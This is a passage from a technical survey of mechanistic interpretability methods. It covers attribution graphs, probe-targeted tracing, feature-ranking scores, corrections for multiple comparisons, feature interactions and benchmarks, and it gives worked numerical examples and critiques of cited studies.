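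Suppose a transcoder splits the MLP layer's 3.0 into 2.0 from feature A, 0.8 from feature B and 0.2 that it fails to reproduce. Feature A has a strength of 2.0 and adds 1.0 to the score per unit of strength. Of that strength, 1.5 comes from the attention head and 0.5 from the embedding. We can now pass feature A's share back to its sources:

| Source | Direct contribution | Through feature A | Total |
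|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Attention head | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Feature B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Part the transcoder misses | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All other components | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The attention head is the largest source, although the MLP layer got most of the credit in the first split. These totals are valid only while feature A stays active. If A's threshold is 1, removing the head lowers A's input to 0.5, which switches A off. The score then falls by 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2 instead of 2.7.

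Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this calculation to whole models at the AI company Anthropic. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, an attribution graph then connects the input tokens, the active features and the output logits. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

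A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the change in the target's input per unit of that strength. To keep these influences linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold two things at the values they take on the prompt: the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each position. The input to every feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

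The target is usually the logit of the next token. In one example, a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from each of the last three words to features that promote that word's first letter, and from those features to the output. Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

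On the prompt being traced, the graph's underlying model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because "error nodes" supply whatever the transcoders get wrong. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace ends when it reaches one. When a request to write malware used scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal to its source.

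Another gap is that the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model may continue with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). A standard graph also omits inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on their having been suppressed.

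Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing features and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers after it. A long path in a graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the model until an intervention confirms it.

Researchers also disagree about whether tracing requires a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how a small Pythia model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 sparse features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. They caution that the error terms are too coarse for a fair comparison with neurons. The circuit they interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and explained 21% of the performance. In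 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly on MLP neurons and found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

### Making the probe's score the target

An attribution graph can explain any weighted sum of activations, not only a logit. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* accepts arbitrary directions as targets. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues trace probe scores this way and call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. In their example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform…", and a model may then predict the harmless word "removed". A graph for that word explains the prediction but not how the model registered that the quoted message was toxic.

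Palit and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each of four concepts, they built a probe from the difference between the two classes' average activations at the last token. For toxicity, they paired offensive comments with detoxified versions. For sentiment, they used positive and negative film reviews, and for truthfulness, true and false statements, many of them about cities. For reasoning, they used questions that require several steps and questions that require recalling one fact.

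They traced the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply, considering only layers whose accuracy was close to the best. Suppose the average score at five successive layers is 0.2, 0.5, 3.5, 3.8 and 3.9, while accuracy is 60%, 71%, 93%, 94% and 95%. The rule picks the third layer, where the score rises most and the model seems to be writing the concept into the residual stream, even though accuracy peaks at the fifth. In Gemma, this rule selected layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

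The layer where a concept's score rises most steeply may not be where the concept first forms. A layer could raise the scores of positive and negative examples alike, for instance by enlarging the whole activation. In Gemma, probes could already detect toxicity in early layers, and the features that best predicted the toxicity score came from the first layer. Layer 22 may therefore amplify a signal that the model computed much earlier. The cross-layer transcoder can make it hard to tell whether layer 22 computes the signal or amplifies it, because the transcoder's first-layer features can contribute directly to the reconstructed output of layer 22.

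### Removing the traced features

Palit and colleagues used 50 prompts per concept. For each prompt, they made one graph for the probe's score and one for the next-token logit. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the logit's graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score after each removal, with the flip rate in brackets. The flip rate here is the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

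| Model and concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Logit-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
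| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

For toxicity in Gemma, removing the probe-only features cut the score by more than half without changing any next token. Removing the logit-only features changed every next token but barely affected the score. Palit and colleagues call this pattern a double dissociation and conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate circuits.

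Part of the pattern follows from how the features were chosen. A feature enters a graph because it contributes to that graph's target, and the probe-only group excludes everything that contributes strongly to the logit. If the graphs were perfectly accurate, removing the probe-only group could hardly change the next token. The ablations are still useful because they test whether the linear graphs correctly predict the effect of removing features.

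The three-signal model shows why a double dissociation does not imply separate circuits. Its output is 2·h1 + h3. Suppose a probe's score is h1 + h2. Removing the probe-only signal, h2, changes only the score, and removing the logit-only signal, h3, changes only the output, so the double dissociation is perfect. But the output depends mainly on h1, which also supplies half the probe's score.

The results for shared features suggest a similar overlap in the real models. In Gemma, removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only ones, and changed 38% of the next tokens. For truthfulness, removing the shared features reduced the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed 67% of the next tokens. These figures are hard to reconcile with Palit and colleagues' claim that the two circuits do not overlap causally.

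Truthfulness in Llama did not show the double dissociation, because removing the probe-only features left the score at 0.11. This was a weak test, since the probe was only 55.2% accurate at the chosen layer and had about 11 features of its own. For sentiment in Llama, Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in the size of the score, but the score went from −0.47 to 2.40, which is about five times as far from zero and on the other side. Removing one side of a set of opposing contributions can have this effect, so the size of a change is hard to interpret.

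The experiment also lacks a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of the 100% flip rate comes from general damage. In Gemma, the logit-only groups were about two to four times as large as the probe-only groups. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because for toxicity in Llama the logit-only group was smaller (about 203 features against 244) and still changed every next token. *Decodability is Not Causality* includes such a control when it compares features behind a probe with features behind the output. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a similar one. Removing four attention heads lowered accuracy on the task under study from 98% to 40%, while removing four matched heads from the same layer had no effect.

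A flip rate of zero on 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The flip rate also misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the most likely token.

### What the traced features respond to

Tracing can also help to test whether a readout is valid, because it identifies features whose meaning researchers can examine. Palit and colleagues looked for the features that best predicted each prompt's probe score. For toxicity, two first-layer features stood out. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to strong swear words and slurs. This fits the training data, in which the detoxified comments keep the topic but change the offensive wording. It does not support the assertion by Palit and colleagues that such pairs isolate an intent to harm. (A later section discusses how far probes depend on explicit text.)

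Several other features mark the topic or form of the text. The most informative feature for sentiment was active in 87 of 100 prompts, with nearly the same strength in positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews. A prominent feature for reasoning appeared in the graphs of 71 multi-step questions and no recall questions, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The two kinds of question came from different benchmarks, a weakness that Sahoo and colleagues also found in probes for reasoning types. One of the main features for truthfulness responds to place names, which occur in both true and false statements.

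The labels also need caution. In their analysis of toxicity, Palit and colleagues describe the same film-review feature as a detector of swear words and slurs. Such words are unlikely to have appeared in 87% of the film reviews, so at least one of the two labels is probably too narrow or wrong.

The named features also account reasonably well for the toxicity score, but for only a small part of the other two. For toxicity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.86. For sentiment, the regression explained only 8% of the variation at the chosen layer, and for reasoning it explained at most 14% at any layer. Palit and colleagues selected the features by correlation and did not remove them one at a time to measure their effects.

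Marks and colleagues had already shown that tracing can improve a readout. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They traced the sparse features behind its output and had a person judge which were irrelevant to the task. The person did this without any data in which gender and profession disagreed. They then removed those features and tested the classifier on balanced data.

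| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The original output matched gender better than profession. After the removal, the output matched gender little better than chance, which is strong evidence that the removed features had carried the gender signal. The method depends on a person recognising such features from their labels. It worked for gender, but an unwanted signal would be easier to miss if its features had no obvious labels.

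### The shape of a graph and the accuracy of a probe

Palit and colleagues also asked whether the shape of a graph predicts how accurate a probe is. They described each graph with 35 measurements, such as its density and how strongly influence is concentrated in a few nodes, and averaged these over 100 prompts for each combination of concept and layer. A regression model used the averages to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer of Gemma, and its predictions had a rank correlation of ρ = 0.91 with the actual values. A baseline that used only the layer's average accuracy across concepts reached 0.08.

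In cross-validation, the regression could still learn from the layers next to the one it was predicting. This makes the task easier, because graphs from adjacent layers share about 90% of their features from the middle of the network onwards. For sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, a regression trained without the concept in question still reached 0.93 to 0.95, which neighbouring layers of the same concept cannot explain. The result did not carry over well to Llama. The overall correlation there was 0.81, but fell to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero, after Palit and colleagues subtracted each concept's average accuracy. For concepts left out of training, the correlation ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

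The direction they traced also differs from the one whose accuracy they predicted. The graphs explain the plain difference between class averages, while the accuracy figures are for a version that corrects for how activations vary within each class. Palit and colleagues suggest that graph shape could serve as a "probe-free indicator" of how well a model has internalised a concept, but building the graph requires a probe direction.

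Even a perfect correlation here would show only how readable a concept is. An attribution graph for a probe ends at the layer where the probe reads, so it leaves out everything the model does with the signal afterwards. To test whether Gemma uses its toxicity signal, a researcher would need a behaviour that should depend on toxicity, such as answering whether a comment is offensive. If Gemma uses the signal, swapping the traced features between an offensive comment and its detoxified version should reverse the answer. Palit and colleagues measured the next token after a short comment, which may not depend on toxicity at all.

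## Ranking many candidate signals

Ablating one sparse feature takes one extra run of the model per prompt. A sparse autoencoder for a single layer can have 16,384 features, so testing each of them on 600 prompts would take almost ten million runs. Researchers therefore rank the features with a score that takes little compute and intervene only on those near the top. Different scores can put almost entirely different features at the top.

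### The scores in use

Suppose feature i has strength f_i on a prompt and writes in direction d_i. Let w be a probe's weight vector and M the output we want to explain, such as the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False".

*Probe alignment* is w·d_i, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the probe's score. Computing it requires no prompts, so it doesn't account for how strongly the feature is active or what later layers do with it.

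*Gradient sensitivity* is the rate at which the output changes as the feature gets stronger:

g_i = ∂M/∂f_i = d_i·∇M(h).

One backward pass gives this rate for every feature. Like alignment, the rate can be high for a feature that is never active.

*Activation times gradient*, f_i·g_i, estimates how far M would fall if the feature's strength were set to zero. The *measured effect of ablation* is the actual fall, M(h) − M(h − f_i·d_i). It is the most direct of these scores, but it applies only when the rest of the activation stays unchanged.

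Three features show how the cheap scores can disagree.

| Feature | Alignment w·d | Activation f | Gradient g | f·g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Alignment ranks A first, the gradient ranks C first, and activation times gradient ranks B first. Removing C would change nothing because it is not active, but steering by adding one unit of C would raise the output by about 5. The right score therefore depends on which intervention a researcher has in mind.

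The product f·g only estimates how much M falls when the feature is removed, because the gradient can change as the feature shrinks. If M = max(0, f − 3) and f is 4, the gradient is 1 and the product is 4, but removing the feature lowers M only from 1 to 0. If M is the smaller of f and 1, the gradient at f = 4 is 0 and so is the product, but removing the feature still lowers M from 1 to 0.

The order of multiplying and averaging matters too. Suppose a feature has strength 10 and gradient 1 on one prompt in ten, and both are 0 on the rest. Multiplying strength by gradient on each prompt and then averaging gives 1. Multiplying the average strength by the average gradient gives 0.1, which understates the feature's effect tenfold.

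*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares gradient-based estimates with scores that use only observed activations and outputs, such as correlations and probe weights. It proves that these observational scores generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention. In the three-signal model, for example, h1 equals h2 on every input, so the outputs 2·h1 + h3 and 2·h2 + h3 are identical on all real data, and correlations cannot show which formula the model uses. A gradient distinguishes the two formulas because it is calculated from the model's own computation.

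Guo and colleagues tested four language models on tasks such as naming a country's capital. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient estimate got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and a linear probe got it right in 17% to 35%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because it read only the last token position and was marked wrong whenever it predicted no change. In three of the models, the gradient method estimated a real effect for about a third of the selected features while the probe predicted almost no effect, mostly because those features were never active at the last position.

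The gradient estimate was nearly exact for small steering steps. It still almost always had the right sign for steps scaled to a feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, it was off by more than half for most features.

Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features per task on one part of the data and measured the effect of removing them on another. Sets chosen by the gradient estimate had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights, for every model and task. They did so in only three of the four models when compared with sets chosen by a more elaborate importance score that allows for dependence between features.

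### TCAV and its random concepts

The use of gradients to test a named concept goes back to image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects striped images and random images and trains a linear probe to tell them apart at one layer. The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v. For each zebra image x, the sensitivity to stripes is

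S(x) = ∇M(h(x))·v,

where M is the logit for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

The score counts only signs, so a concept that raises the logit by 0.001 per unit on 95% of images scores the same as one that raises it by 10 per unit on as many images. A direction can also score high by chance. If the logit were a weighted sum of the activations, its gradient would be the same for every image, and any direction would score exactly 0 or 1.

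Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. A direction learned from a meaningless concept should score high in some runs and low in others, so they use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They also halve the significance threshold to allow for two tests.

The test guards against unstable directions, but a statistically significant effect can still be tiny. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so an average of 0.51 is significant. Halving the significance threshold is also not enough of a correction when an analyst tries dozens of concepts at every layer.

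More recently, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the same kind of sensitivity into three factors for language models. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability q of words associated with it. For a small step along v, the change in q is approximately

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the change in all the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor is large if later layers respond to the step at all. The second equals √(q(1 − q)), so it is small when the concept's words are almost impossible or almost certain. The third depends on whether the step raises the logits of the concept's words more than those of other words.

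When the first factor was low, the effect fell by 84%, and when the second was low, it fell by 95%. When the third was low, a direction could suppress its own concept. All three factors depend on the prompt, so a ranking computed on one kind of text may not hold for another. Shafran and Geva also found that linear probes often pick directions that later layers barely respond to. Restricting the probes to more influential directions improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

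### Two rankings of a truth probe's features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, published in September 2026, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues compared rankings on a single probe. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". Their truth probe, which reads layer 20 at the last token before the answer, still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

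A sparse autoencoder split the same activations into 16,384 features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked these by the size of w·d and, separately, by the average size of the gradient of the "True" minus "False" logit. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. Two random lists of 100 would share 0.6 features on average, so the rankings are related, but most of their top features differ.

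They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers flipped. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

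Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score more than removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Removing the aligned features also took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the shared features), so the size of the edit does not explain the difference in flipped answers. The gap was narrower on statements not used in the ranking, where removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing 28 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

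The paper attributes the shared set's success to its features being both active and aligned. But neither ranking measures activity, so a feature that appears in both is not necessarily active.

To build the activation-aware selection, Tiwari and colleagues gave every feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights so that the weighted sum of f_i(w·d_i) reproduced the probe's score with as few features as possible. This method uses no gradients or interventions, yet editing the features it selected flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. The probe was therefore a reasonable guide to what the model uses, and the ranking by alignment failed because it left out activation. Some of the selection's lead may come from making a larger edit, because it favours strongly active features.

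The selection also had the largest effect on the probe's score, so features that change that score can also change behaviour. The study did not test activation times gradient, the score that worked well for Guo and colleagues.

A changed answer means little if the model has stopped answering the question. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked coherence, the share of responses that were still "True" or "False", and interpreted a changed answer only when coherence held. Coherence stayed at 100% throughout. This rules out gibberish, but a damaged model that always said "False" would also score 100%.

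The direction of the flips is a further check. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because the model originally answered "True" 710 times. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 changed answers had been correct. Most flips therefore happened on true statements, although more than half of the model's original "True" answers were about false ones. Losing evidence of truth would produce this pattern, but it is not obvious that a general bias towards "False" would. Another possible explanation is that the model was least sure of these answers, because calling a true statement true went against its instructions.

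The flip rate rose to 31% when Tiwari and colleagues had removed 96 shared features, then fell to 10% when they had removed all 126. Both rankings use absolute values, so they mix features that favour "True" with features that favour "False". Suppose the logit difference is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, where one feature contributes the +2 and another the −2. Removing the first feature changes the difference to −1 and flips the answer. Removing the second as well brings the difference back to 1 and restores the original answer. Consistent with this explanation, the average difference fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then rose to 1.87. Its average absolute value across statements stayed between 1.7 and 2.8, so the model remained confident in its answers.

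The random control in this study is easy to beat because most of the 16,384 features are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a stricter control that uses other features with a similar activation frequency and average strength.

### How a search produces false winners

When candidates are ranked, one will come first even if none is related to the concept. Suppose 1,024 candidates are unrelated to a concept, and their correlations with it vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the candidates are independent, the highest correlation will typically be about 0.32. A researcher who saw only that candidate might conclude that it is related to the concept.

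*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* correlates the main directions of variation at each layer of an untrained BERT with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5% level, although the network has learned nothing.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,024 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00005. The corrected threshold is stricter than necessary when many candidates carry similar information, because the tests are then not 1,024 independent chances of a false positive.

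A *max-statistic* test takes such overlaps into account. It repeatedly shuffles the labels, scores every candidate on the shuffled data, and records only the best score from each shuffle. The p-value has the same formula as in the test against randomised networks, but counts the shuffles whose best score is at least the observed best. The observed best is thus compared with the best scores from equally large searches.

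Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied this test to Mistral-7B. The study asks whether the model arranges demographic groups in the same way as their opinions. Each group combines two attributes, such as an age range and a political party. Robbani measured how much every two groups differed in their answers to Pew surveys and how much the model's activations differed when a prompt described each group. The score of an attention head is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. (Robbani calls a high score "faithful", which here means only that it matches the survey.)

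On shuffled data, the best of 1,024 heads had a 95th-percentile correlation of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes, so one search in twenty would do at least as well on noise. On the real data, the six winning heads had correlations between 0.45 and 0.74, and all six passed the test.

A winning head that passes is better than noise, but its score is still too high, because the highest correlation is usually partly due to luck. Robbani therefore also estimated the scores on held-out data, by choosing the head with three wordings of the prompt and scoring it on a fourth, and by choosing it with half the groups and scoring it on the other half. The table gives both estimates as a range. Its last column is for a causal test of layer 11.

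| Attributes | Best head | Held-out estimates | p-value of the causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.11 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.27 |

The correction was largest for the weakest results. For race and religion, the held-out score was at most about 70% of the original, and the choice of head changed with almost every split of the data.

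Researchers who want a list of features can limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of the list that is false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with "knockoffs". For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then receives both versions. If the real feature gets a weight of 0.9 and its copy 0.2, the feature's score is 0.7. Useless features are equally likely to get positive and negative scores, so researchers can use the number of strongly negative scores to estimate how many of the strongly positive ones are false.

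Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, using film review sentiment as the label, and selected 129 at a target rate of 10%. The guarantee depends on modelling the activations as normally distributed, which fits sparse features poorly because they are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but the method may have missed some of them. The selected features are related to the sentiment of the text, but the test does not show whether Pythia uses them.

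### Good matches that do not predict use

In a causal test, Robbani replaced the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 at the token that names the group with values from a prompt about another group. If the model uses this information, its predicted answers should move towards the other group's real answers. The corrected significance threshold for the 12 tests, some of which were at another layer, was 0.0042. Only the combination of race and ideology passed, and it was one of the two with the weakest match to the surveys. The combinations with the best matches, age with party and education with income, showed no significant effect after correction.

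Six combinations are too few to establish whether match and use are related in general. There was also little behaviour for a change inside the model to alter, since replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error. The best matches did not identify the clearest causal effect, but Robbani ran this part on only one model.

The causal test also shows why it matters to count only independent observations. Robbani compared 12 pairs of groups on 20 questions each. When Robbani searched all 32 layers and treated the 240 results as independent, the effect for race and ideology had a corrected p-value of 0.0005. But the 20 results for each pair share the same two groups, and treating each pair as one observation raised the p-value to 0.066. The result at layer 11 holds up only because Robbani had chosen that layer before searching the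 others.

A second study from September 2026 found a similarly weak link in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its steps before answering. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether the written reasoning involves the same internal concepts as a direct answer. They ran five models on four sets of questions, once with reasoning and once without, and kept the questions on which both answers agreed. A sparse autoencoder listed the features active at the answer position in each run. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap in three ways, including the cosine between the two lists of strengths. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded

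Δp = p(answer before removal) − p(answer after removal).

Overlap was fairly high but was a weak predictor of Δp. When the cosine was above its median, Δp was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The correlation was usually higher in late layers and sometimes negative in early ones.

The shared features mattered as a group. Removing equally many features that were active in only one run had almost no effect, even when Wang and colleagues matched the size of the edit. But removing the same number of the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so overlap with the reasoning was no better than activation strength as a way to find influential features. Some shared features may also have more to do with the form of the answer than with the reasoning, because both runs were about to produce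 the same answer at that position.

### Features that act together

A ranking gives each feature a separate score, but features can depend on one another. For two features, the interaction is the joint effect of removing both minus the sum of their single effects:

I(1,2) = E(1,2) − E(1) − E(2).

If the output is 1 when either feature is present, as with the two copies of a signal in max(h1, h2), removing one feature changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and single ablations miss both features. If the output is 1 only when both features are present, removing either one already lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and single ablations count the same loss twice.

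The first case occurs in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help write "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit difference between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals.

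Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup can score the same as an irrelevant component on every measure computed one component at a time in the intact model. They remove the known heads first and then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining head has grown. This avoids testing pairs and takes only a few runs per candidate for each prompt. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

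Effects can also overlap, as in the second case. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of gene activity rather than language, describes 20 pairs of related features. Removing both features in a pair always had a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and the median ratio of the joint effect to that sum was 0.74.

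Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much such interactions matter for ranking whole sets. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and removed hundreds of random subsets. They fitted one model that adds up a separate effect for each feature and another that also includes pair effects, then tested both on new subsets. Across 18 combinations of language model and behaviour, the additive model ranked the subsets with an average correlation of 0.978, and adding pair effects raised this to 0.996. Interactions mattered more when the researchers combined steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. There, adding pair effects raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

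Single ablations may still not be enough, despite the high figure for the additive model. Ma and colleagues estimated each feature's effect by averaging over many random subsets, in which its backups were often missing. In the either-or example, such an average gives each feature an effect of 0.5, while removing it from the intact model gives 0. Their main tests also used fairly late layers, which leave less computation in which features could interact.

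Testing which features are sufficient has a related weakness. In the either-or example, keeping either feature alone preserves the output, so a search for the smallest sufficient set could return either one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that switching features on resolves the ambiguity. On an input where both are absent, adding either one changes the output from 0 to 1, which reveals that the model can use both.

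### A procedure for a large search

A search through thousands of features can combine these methods in the following order.

1. **Check the features themselves.** A ranking of sparse features is of little use if they miss the signal. When Tiwari and colleagues applied their method to a probe for code that cheats on its tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing the top features changed the probe's verdict on the reconstructed activations but hardly ever on the real ones.

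2. **Divide the prompts into three parts**, for ranking, intervention and confirmation. Variants of the same statement or template belong in the same part, since they are not independent.

3. **Screen cheaply.** Activation times gradient needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt for all the features together, so 600 prompts take 600 of each. Keeping the sign separates features that support the answer from those that oppose it. It is worth adding some strongly active features with low scores, because the estimate can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off.

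4. **Correct for the search.** For scores that use labels, the max-statistic test should repeat every choice the researcher made, including layers, token positions and prompt wordings. Twenty shuffles are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. Gradient scores use no labels, so a simpler check is to recompute them on prompts that did not influence the ranking.

5. **Remove the survivors one at a time.** With 100 features and 200 prompts, this takes 20,000 runs. The comparison should be with other features of similar frequency and strength, and the researcher should check both the coherence of the answers and the direction in which they change.

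6. **Remove them jointly.** Supporting and opposing features need separate sets, so that their effects do not cancel. With the strongest set removed, a second round of single ablations can reveal backups.

7. **Confirm the final set on the last part of the prompts.** An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Anyone who stops as soon as the result looks good, or concentrates on prompts where it seems likely to fail, needs a method that allows for this. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals for intervention experiments that remain valid in both cases.

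## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

A faithfulness score can be wrong. In the three-signal model we would notice, because we know that the output is 2·h1 + h3, so any method that identifies h2 as used is wrong. Nobody can write down such a formula for a language model. When alignment and gradients rank the same features differently, or INLP and LEACE give different estimates of how much BERT relies on grammatical relations, there is no known answer to check them against. Researchers therefore test their methods on cases where they know at least part of the answer. They specify which variables a model should compute, train small models on tasks with an exact solution, or score explanations that they have deliberately spoiled.

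### Benchmarks with specified variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on shared tasks, models and test data. Its causal-variable track pairs each task with a short algorithm, and a method has to find where a model stores one of the algorithm's variables, such as the carry in two-digit addition. Each submission names a location in the model, a way of splitting the activation there into features, and the features that should hold the variable.

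The benchmark scores an entry by copying its chosen features from one run of the model into another. For example, the carry is 1 in "17 + 25", where the answer is 42, and 0 in "30 + 47". If the chosen features hold the carry, copying them from the second run into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, covers only questions that the model answers correctly without any edit.

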